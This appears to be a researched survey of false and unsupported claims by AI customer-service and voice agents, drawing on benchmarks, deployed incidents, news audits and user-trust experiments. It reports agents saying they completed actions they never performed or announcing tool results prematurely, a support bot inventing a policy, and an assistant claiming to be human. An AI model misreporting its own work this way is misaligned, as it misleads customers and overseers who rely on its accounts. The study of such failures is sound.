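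This problem is large enough to affect published scores. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents in 3,825 spoken conversations with simulated users. In four of the five business settings, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic left the records in the correct state in 34% to 42% of conversations, although it made no adequate tool call in most conversations. In the fifth, logistics, where agents had least to refuse, the figure was 5%. Across all agents and settings, the share of conversations that ended in the correct state averaged about 25 percentage points higher than the share that passed the full test. The full test could also require particular actions and, in 88 of the 135 business scenarios, particular statements or refusals, so the gap includes skipped steps as well as false or missing statements.

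The log of tool calls can contain invented details that don't affect the final score, because an agent can recover from the resulting error message and still pass. Yao and colleagues counted calls that contained a nonexistent customer, product, order or item number. GPT-4o made 0.46 such calls per retail task and GPT-3.5 made 2.08, or 6.34 when it had to write its calls as plain text without reasoning first. These calls show models filling in required values that they don't have, although the invented values aren't claims to a customer.

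Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed retail conversations and attributed 36 to the agent. They put 55% of these down to wrong values in tool calls or wrong information given to the customer. This category includes forgotten details and arithmetic mistakes, so the 55% figure can't be used as a hallucination rate.

### Customers with their own phones

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary phone company whose simulated customers have a simulated phone and 30 tools for inspecting and changing it. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode.

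A program builds the tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with commands that create it, commands that fix it, and a check that it is gone. For example, if the fault is airplane mode, the program switches it on at the start, and the final check may test whether the phone has service. The program produced 2,285 tasks, of which the researchers used 114.

An agent that wrongly says the phone is working fails even if the customer believes it, because the program checks the phone directly. In the phone tasks, passing depends only on this check, so an agent that fixes the fault but blames it on an invented storm still passes. The software also allows written criteria, such as whether the agent identified the cause, but these tasks don't use them.

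Guiding a customer was harder than acting alone. GPT-4.1 passed only 34% of the phone tasks, 18 percentage points less than when it controlled both sets of tools. Newer models do much better. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 87% of airline tasks, 81% of retail tasks and 85% of phone tasks in English.

### The same tasks by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of these tasks into phone calls. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines and speech synthesis reads them aloud. The paper tests three agents, all audio-native models. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and no background noise. The realistic condition adds other accents, traffic noise, audio dropouts, coughs and interruptions. Both use telephone-quality sound.

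| System | Text | Voice, clean | Voice, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

Speech is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 85% and 51%. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, while a voice agent has about a second to reply before the silence becomes awkward. GPT-4.1, which replies without reasoning first, scored only 3 points higher in text than the best voice agent in clean audio. A fairer test of the effect of speech would give the same model the same tasks in text and by voice.

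Accents lowered the average score on the retail tasks by 10 points; the xAI agent lost 18 points and Google's lost 1. Because the accents were synthetic, Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative only.

The scores are already out of date. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had completed 84.7% of English tasks by late October 2026 on the public voice leaderboard of Sierra, the company behind τ-bench and its successors. GPT-5 had achieved about the same score in text, though the leaderboard's settings may differ from those of the earlier study.

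### Twelve failures out of 91

Ray and colleagues also had two raters identify the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. The raters blamed the agent for 77 failures and the simulated customer for 14. Of the agents' failures, 29 were logic errors, 26 were transcription errors, and 12 were hallucinations. In the other 10, the agent stopped responding or ran out of time.

In one call, the agent told the customer, "I've updated your shipping address," without having made any tool call. Anyone with the log can check this claim without using judgement, but the customer can't see the log and may not discover the error until a parcel goes to the old address. Ray and colleagues write that agents frequently invented completed actions like this one, but they don't report how many of the 12 hallucinations were of this type.

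Twelve out of 91 is about 13%, but this doesn't mean that voice agents hallucinate in 13% of calls. The researchers chose the failures to find out what speech and noise add to the difficulty of a task:

- 43 failures came from tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had both passed in text but most of the voice agents had failed in clean audio. Six of these were hallucinations.
- 48 failures came from tasks that most of the voice agents had passed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio. Six of these were hallucinations as well.

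This selection leaves out tasks that were too hard for one of the text models, unless most voice agents passed them in clean audio. It also leaves out every successful call, so an agent that updated the address correctly and then invented a delivery date would not appear. Because each call has only one label, an agent that misheard a name, failed to find the account and then claimed to have changed it would probably count as a transcription failure. The rate across all calls could be higher or lower than 13%.

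The two raters agreed on 76 of the 91 failures and settled the rest by discussion. With only 12 hallucinations in total, a few different decisions would change the count noticeably.

### Words that nobody said

A voice agent can make an unsupported claim because its speech recognition software got the caller's words wrong. This software usually uses a neural network to predict the most likely text for the sound. When noise covers part of a sentence, the network may fill the gap with words that commonly come next, producing fluent, plausible text that the caller never said. Researchers call text with no basis in the sound a speech recognition hallucination, to distinguish it from an ordinary error such as transcribing "fifty" as "fifteen".

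The usual measure of recognition, the word error rate, doesn't separate the two:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

If a caller gives the code "three four five" and the software records "three four nine five", it has added one word to the original three, so the word error rate is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. Recording "three nine five" gives the same rate, because the software has replaced one word.

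Bhosale and colleagues measured this rate for details that callers used to prove their identity, such as account numbers. The rate averaged 17.1% over a simulated phone line with background noise. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest rate, at 10.4%, while the smaller version of the same model had a rate of 20.2%. Nova 2 Sonic's rate was 33.3%, but it tried to use such details in far fewer calls than the other agents. Ray and colleagues found that identity checks were the main obstacle in the failures they reviewed. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and could do nothing else until they had found the account.

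An error in an identity check usually stops the call, because a wrong account number matches either no record or the wrong one. An added word in a request can be harder to notice. Suppose a caller asks a hotel's agent for "a room on Friday", but noise from a passing lorry causes the software to record "a room on Friday and Saturday". The agent finds a room free on both nights, books it successfully through the booking tool, and tells the caller, "I've booked your room for the weekend." The caller wanted only Friday night but hangs up without noticing the mistake, because "the weekend" doesn't make clear that the booking is for two nights.

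The agent's statement matches the booking log, and the booking matches the written transcript. An auditor who read only these records would conclude that the caller had asked for two nights and later changed their mind. Only the recording shows that the word "Saturday" came from the software. If an audio-native model makes this mistake, the tool call may be the first written trace of it.

A test like τ-Voice would detect this error because the correct final database contains a one-night booking. A working hotel has no correct database to compare against, but it can reduce the risk by having the agent read back the exact dates before booking, since "for the weekend" is too vague to expose the mistake.

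### Results announced before they exist

Voice agents increasingly start several tools at once and keep talking while the tools run. This gives them a new way to make false action claims, because they can mistake a task they have started for one they have finished. Joi-Bench-Task, designed by He and colleagues and released in November 2026, tests for this. In the main tasks, a simulated user makes five requests at once, and the tools take between 5 and 60 seconds to return results. While some tools are still running, the user may add a request, withdraw one or ask for one to be done first.

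In the recordings, He and colleagues found a recurring fault in Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live. After the user changed a request, these agents invented results for other tools, sometimes announcing them before those tools had finished. The researchers suggest that the agents had trouble telling completed work from work in progress.

The way developers connect the agents to their tools may also contribute. Grok's interface requires the software to submit all outstanding results before asking the agent to continue, so the agent may have nothing to report while the slowest tool runs. But Gemini's results could arrive one at a time, so this can't fully explain the fault in both agents.

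He and colleagues don't report how often it happened, and we can't work it out from their other scores. When users asked about progress, agents responded in 92.5% to 100% of cases, but this score counts any reply, so an invented "nearly finished" would pass. Another score measures whether the agent obtained and announced every required result. Gemini did so in 60% of cases when the user made no changes and in 40% to 50% when they did. An agent could fail this test either by inventing a result or by forgetting one.

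A test that checks only the final database can't detect a premature report. Suppose an agent says after 10 seconds that it has booked a table, and the booking tool succeeds after 60. By then the database is correct and the statement is true. If the tool fails instead, the user may already have hung up. To detect both cases, a checker has to compare when the agent made each claim with when the tool returned its result. He et al. list VAmoS Bench, another 2026 test, as checking whether spoken claims are consistent with what the tools did.

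Bhosale and colleagues describe a user who wrongly believed a task was complete, an error that no tool log would have revealed. In one of their settings, the agent directs a simulated pedestrian through city streets without being able to see them. It relies on a map, an approximate location and the pedestrian's descriptions of their surroundings. In one conversation, xAI's agent guided the pedestrian to a market, their first stop, and then towards the United Nations visitor entrance. The pedestrian never reached the entrance but believed they had when the call ended. The transcript looked like a success, and only the simulation's record of the pedestrian's position showed otherwise. The study doesn't report how often agents falsely told users that a task was complete.

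### Tasks with faulty answer keys

A score based on the final database is only as reliable as the answer key. Yano and colleagues translated τ-bench into Japanese and checked its airline and retail tasks by hand and with trial runs. They judged about 10% of the original tasks invalid because they were impossible or had more than one reasonable outcome. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key.

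Faulty tasks can account for many of a strong model's remaining failures. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95.1% of the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair but only 27.8% of the six that did, so those six produced about two-thirds of its airline failures. Failures on the faulty tasks reflect errors in the test rather than unreliable claims by the model.

Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring software. If a model returned an empty reply or a badly formatted tool call, the software treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and then left the attempt out of the results. The small model Qwen3.5-4B returned so many empty replies that its airline score fell from 93.3% to 28.7% when the empty replies counted as failures. The change made little difference to the strongest models' scores.

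Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used judge models to assess τ³-bench, a later version in which Sierra had corrected earlier faults. Two judges rated how well the expected behaviour in its airline tasks fitted the customer's request, giving average scores of 3.5 and 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers note that the expected behaviour usually gives only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the outcome is wrong. However, the answer key then specifies little about what the agent should tell the customer along the way, where many unsupported claims would occur.

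### Customers who depart from their instructions

The simulated customer is also a language model and can make things up. Mishra and colleagues read τ-bench conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides and found that customers sometimes departed from their instructions, typically late in a conversation. If a customer instructed to cancel one flight asks to cancel two, an agent that correctly cancels both fails the test because the final database doesn't match the expected one. The paper also uses "agent hallucination" for any incorrect or incomplete response, including a forgotten item, so its examples cover much more than unsupported claims.

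Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. They classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Setting | Conversations | With any customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the last row to the simulated phone, which in effect grounds the customer as designers ground an agent. When an agent asks the customer to check the signal, a tool returns the answer, so the language model playing the customer has less to make up.

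Newer models still have this problem. In the Japanese retail tasks, Yano and colleagues used GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, as both agent and customer. A judge model attributed 36 of the failures to the customer and 23 to the agent. The researchers think the model follows its instructions as a customer less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

Changing the model that plays the customer can also change an agent's score. Bhosale and colleagues tested GPT-Realtime-2.1 with three models as the caller, in 45 conversations each. Its pass rates with the three callers were 27%, 38% and 58%. Part of this spread is due to chance, but the spread is large enough to reverse many comparisons between agents tested with different callers.

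Simulated customers may also be too easy to mislead. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably one that plugs into the wall. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer approved the exchange without checking the lamp's features. Yao et al. argue that real customers also vary in knowledge and attention, so agents should be able to handle such customers. But a real customer may know what the old lamp looked like, compare the new one with a photograph, or ask why the refund is late. Ray et al. and Bhosale et al. both describe their simulated callers as more patient than real ones. Tests with such callers can show that an agent made a false claim, but not whether a person would have noticed it.

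## Deployed chatbots and voice assistants, and whether users notice

Unlike simulated customers, real customers can lose money when an agent misinforms them. Some keep records, and one customer's screenshot became evidence in a case against an airline.

### Two false policies and a scripted mother

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how a chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver at the reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied six days after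 the chat. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow requests after travel.

The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal called the argument about liability "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The two fares add up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the award is slightly low.)

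The chatbot's claim contradicted Air Canada's policy, so it is an intrinsic hallucination if one compares only the reply and the policy. How the chatbot produced the claim is unknown. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its software, and the chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model may have composed the reply, or an employee may have written it years earlier and got the policy wrong. Moffatt was misled either way, but if an employee wrote the reply, Air Canada could have fixed the mistake by editing one paragraph.

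In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI-powered program for writing code, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was a bot and that the policy did not exist. The story spread through Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on Reddit for the incorrect response and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

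The bot's claim was false rather than merely unsupported, because a company's list of its own policies is complete. A customer would also find the claim hard to doubt, since many subscription services limit devices. The user had described a real fault, and the bot gave a plausible cause.

In February 2026, Australian newspapers and social media carried stories about Olive, the phone assistant of the supermarket chain Woolworths. According to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), a caller who gave a date of birth wrote that Olive "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". This statement about a machine's own life is false, but a model did not make it up. Woolworths explained that a staff member had written responses about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that it had now removed them.

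That explanation fits one complaint less well, because the company's statement covers only birthdays. A user on X wrote that Olive had told their mother that it was a real person and had recalled its own mother's angry voice. Woolworths had announced in January that it was working with Google to let Olive do more, such as plan meals, so a language model may have written some replies. RNZ's article includes no recording or log that would show whether one did. A University of Sydney commentary on the episode, *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), argues that a company cannot outsource accountability to an algorithm. The Canadian tribunal took a similar view when it held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

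### News answers checked by journalists

People who audit general assistants choose a subject and check the answers against published facts, because these assistants have no company policy to contradict. The largest such audit of news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, taken from their audiences, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising.

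They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Gemini accounted for much of the 45%. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. Most of the gap came from sourcing, as Gemini often failed to link to the pages it mentioned or linked to the wrong ones. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

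None of these figures is a hallucination rate. The sourcing category, at 31%, includes answers with no sources at all, and the accuracy category, at 20%, includes facts that were true until recently. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. An outdated source could explain the ChatGPT and Gemini answers, but Copilot's answer contradicted itself by also giving the date of Francis's death.

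Quotations can be checked more objectively, by looking for the words on the cited page. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotes that do not appear in the cited articles or, as far as the journalists could tell, anywhere else. It also reworded a third, from a union leader, and left it in quotation marks. All of these assistants could search the web, but, as in the tests by Fan and colleagues, the genuine articles they linked to did not always support the sentences that cited them.

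Accuracy varied widely by question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. The death toll had kept changing, and assistants mixed information from articles published on different days. Of 3,113 questions, including ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17.

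The BBC had run a smaller, roughly comparable study six months earlier. Among answers that BBC journalists assessed, the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The EBU notes small differences in method between the rounds. The true improvement may be larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones.

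The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they also use the report to ask for more control over how AI companies use their work. But it prints many of the faulty answers beside the originals, so readers can judge those for themselves. Its age is a bigger limitation, since ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event in July 2026, still relied on the 2025 figures, while citing a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. The share was 7% in the equivalent survey a year earlier.

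### What developers measure on their own traffic

Developers can study the questions people actually send, which no outside auditor sees. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts errors on real ChatGPT prompts with web search on. It accompanied OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, which describes the model's tests and risks. The last column below is calculated from the others.

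| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply | Incorrect claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is large, and the newer model gave almost as much correct information. Part of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o came with shorter or vaguer replies, since it also made fewer correct claims. The table also supports two accurate but different summaries of gpt-5-thinking. About one reply in 20 contained a major error, but the model made roughly one incorrect claim for every three replies. Most of those incorrect claims must have been minor, or several must have fallen in the same reply.

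OpenAI's later figures are hard to compare with these. According to AIgazine, a news site, the system card for GPT-5.2 gives that model an error rate of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of replies, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The same card reportedly gives GPT-5 Thinking 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of replies, where the earlier chart had 4.5% and 4.8%. The same model's error rate thus fell by about three quarters per claim but rose by about half per reply, so if AIgazine copied the numbers correctly, OpenAI had changed the test. The newer figure for replies may count any error, not just major ones. With seven claims to a reply and 1.1% of them wrong, about 7% of replies would contain an error, which is close to the reported 7.3%.

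OpenAI's claims for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, give only relative changes. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claims that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous model on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. A cut of 37.3% could take a rate from 40% to 25% or from 4% to 2.5%. The flagged conversations are also harder than average, because an earlier model had already failed on them. They include only errors that somebody noticed, so the 37.3% figure doesn't show whether the model makes fewer of the errors that users miss.

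Benchmarks labeled "production" do not always reflect typical traffic. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for the "production benchmarks" in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and warns that their error rates do not represent average use. The addendum covers disallowed content rather than factual error.

### Twenty false claims put to three voice assistants

The figures so far for general assistants all come from text. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (February 2026) published NewsGuard's audit of three voice assistants. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims circulating online, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. For each claim, an "innocent" prompt asked whether it was true, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked how or why it had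 happened, and a "malign" prompt asked for a script that presented it as fact. An assistant failed if it repeated the claim with authority, and passed if it corrected the claim or avoided answering.

| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 of 20 |
| Malign | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0 of 20 |
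| All | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 60 |

The opening paragraph of NewsGuard's article swaps the figures for malign prompts, giving 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini. The figures in the table match those later in the article, and only these add up to NewsGuard's totals. The percentages for the other two kinds of prompt come from NewsGuard's chart, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reproduces. The swap matters little in practice, because the two assistants differed by only one answer.

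In most of these failures, the falsehood came from the user rather than the assistant. For example, if someone asks ChatGPT for a radio script saying that Algerian media leaked a French military document, and it writes one, it has obeyed a request that it should perhaps have refused. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucination, draws a related distinction between human-driven misinformation, which comes from bias, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive, and a model's hallucinations, which come from predicting likely words. A malign prompt tests whether a model will help produce human-driven misinformation.

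Leading prompts fall in between. A user who asks why an event happened may sincerely believe that it did, and an assistant that accepts the false premise has deferred to a mistaken user, as Chen and colleagues' annotators found in text. If the assistant also gives a reason for the imaginary event, it has invented something. NewsGuard's scoring does not separate deferring from inventing. The innocent prompts are the relevant test for an ordinary user who wants to know whether something is true, and ChatGPT and Gemini each failed one of 20. Even in those failures, the assistant may have repeated a false article rather than made anything up.

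A script can also combine the two faults. Gemini's segment about an American immigration officer included the claim that "ongoing investigations" had uncovered his training with the Israeli military. NewsGuard supplied the false claim about the training, but its article does not quote the prompt, so either NewsGuard or Gemini could have introduced the mention of investigations.

Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims. Amazon attributed this to safeguards and to partnerships with news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters, and NewsGuard's headline finding is that access to accurate news can prevent false claims. The audit cannot establish that, because it compared three companies' products, which differ in their models, safeguards and sources. Running one assistant with and without the news feeds would test the explanation. The score also does not measure usefulness, so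 an assistant that declined every question about current events would score as well as Alexa+, although Blachez and colleagues write that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false.

NewsGuard also has a commercial stake in the question, because it sells data on unreliable sources and false claims, and it drew the 20 claims from its proprietary database. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but it may explain why the article presents better news data as the remedy. The audit is already out of date for ChatGPT, because OpenAI announced a new default voice model in July (*GPT-Live System Card*, 2026).

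### Why these numbers do not add up to a rate

Public incidents can't show how often chatbots make errors, because they reveal only a few errors and not the total number of conversations. Suppose a company's chatbot holds a million conversations a year and misstates a policy in one out of every 1,000. It misinforms 1,000 customers, and perhaps one of them takes the company to a tribunal. A chatbot with ten times as many errors would produce the same single case if its customers were a tenth as likely to notice, keep a screenshot and complain. Publicity also favours errors that are easy to turn into a story, so a supermarket assistant that claims to have a mother gets more attention than one that gives a wrong delivery date.

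Audits do have a total, but the auditor chooses it. NewsGuard's 22% for ChatGPT is an average over equal numbers of innocent, leading and malign prompts. If 98% of people's questions about these claims were innocent, 1.9% leading and 0.1% malign, the same results would give about 5%:

0.98 × 5% + 0.019 × 10% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions. Even if they did, the figure would apply only to questions about 20 well-known falsehoods. With one failure in 20 innocent prompts, the underlying rate for such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. The EBU's questions are more likely to be typical because audiences had asked them, but they cover only news.

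Developers have both counts. OpenAI's chart comes closest to a rate for ordinary use, but it covers only one company's product and uses that company's definition of a major error. A hotel chain or an airline could produce a more useful number for its own customers by sampling conversations at random, including those that ended without a complaint, and checking every claim against the policy, the database and the log of actions. If about 1% of conversations contained an unsupported claim, roughly 1,500 conversations would be enough to estimate that share to within half a percentage point. The work is tedious, but a large company could easily do it, and it would be far more informative than counting complaints.

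### Doubting, checking and relying

Complaints undercount errors because customers can report only the errors they notice. Noticing has several parts, which researchers often fail to distinguish. Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy, summarises a literature review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that separates three of them: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting another source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision). A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or habitually check one without doubting it.

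Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer without verifying it, although the reply included a link to the correct policy. The tribunal found this reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was less accurate than another. Moffatt had also phoned the airline that day and learned the approximate fare, but there is no evidence that anyone mentioned the rule about applying after travel. Cursor's customers had no such link and discovered the error by comparing their experiences in public.

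Surveys suggest that many people do not check the sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Self-reports can be inaccurate, but users who never open the source cannot see most of the sourcing errors that the EBU's journalists found. BBC research published with the EBU's study found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as do almost half of those under 35.

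### Learning whether to trust an assistant

People might still learn from experience which assistants to doubt. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Participants didn't know that the researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with one group, always for the wrong answer with another, and for each half of the time with a third. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on the chatbot.

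When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, they learned to go along with a previously helpful chatbot more often (67% of the time) than an unhelpful one (21%). Without that feedback, they went along with the unhelpful chatbot 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so four conversations full of wrong arguments had not put them off. The researchers treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive in this case, so the gap does not mean that people prefer bad advice.

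Participants trusted the assistant from the beginning and withdrew their trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared chatbots with human advisers, participants followed the chatbots' advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time. Conversations also persuaded participants far more than a bare statement that the correct answer was A or B.

Jones and colleagues made the task hard to get right unaided. In a trial run, students answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly below chance, and the instructions for the initial questions forbade looking anything up. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students with an average age of about 22, and they faced no penalty for wrong answers. People buying a plane ticket have more reason to be careful and can search for the policy. The chatbot had also been told to argue a case,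 which may make it more persuasive than a model that has only guessed. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often people accept hallucinations in ordinary use.

The result on feedback is harder to dismiss, because deployed systems give users so little feedback. Someone who asks for the capital of a country may never learn that the answer was wrong. A customer who asks about a refund may find out weeks later, when the money doesn't arrive, and may then blame the refunds department. Task-specific systems tend to produce an outcome that eventually reveals the error, but open conversation often doesn't, so users can keep trusting an assistant that regularly misinforms them.

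### Friendly answers, explanations and buttons

How a system words an answer also affects whether people believe it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One falsehood was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who received the more conversational replies rated the information as more credible.

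Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants were warned about errors and whether they could check the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Some had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among those who clicked. The icon alone did not lower trust, which is discouraging because a line of small print is the cheapest warning a company can add. Nearly half of the participants who had the option checked the answer.

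People who choose to click the button may already be warier, so the button is probably not the only reason for their lower trust. Because every participant received false information, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or more inclined to believe everything. If a chatbot is usually right, making it more believable would do some good.

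*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of the answers a user judged correct that were wrong. The AI in its experiment was right half of the time, so a user who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would have a false trust rate of about 50%. Showing people the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, led them to accept more answers as correct. Explanations that argued only for the answer produced a much higher rate of false trust than the other conditions. The rate was lowest when the explanation covered the answer's weaknesses as well as its merits. Users in that condition also came closest to accepting the correct share of answers, which was half.

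An explanation can make a wrong answer harder to catch. Cursor's support bot, for example, explained an invented device limit by calling it a security feature. If the bot had also said that it could find no published policy on devices, the customer would have had a reason to ask again.

These remedies depend on a screen. Jones and colleagues' participants exchanged text messages, and Liao and Sundar's had a button to click. A caller hears an answer once and has no link to open or earlier line to reread. After a false confirmation, like the changed address in τ-Voice, the caller has nothing to inspect. This doesn't establish that people believe spoken falsehoods more readily than written ones, which an experiment could test by giving the same false answers in both forms. Companies can already send callers a text message with the dates, the price and the new address, generated from the booking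 record rather than from the conversation.
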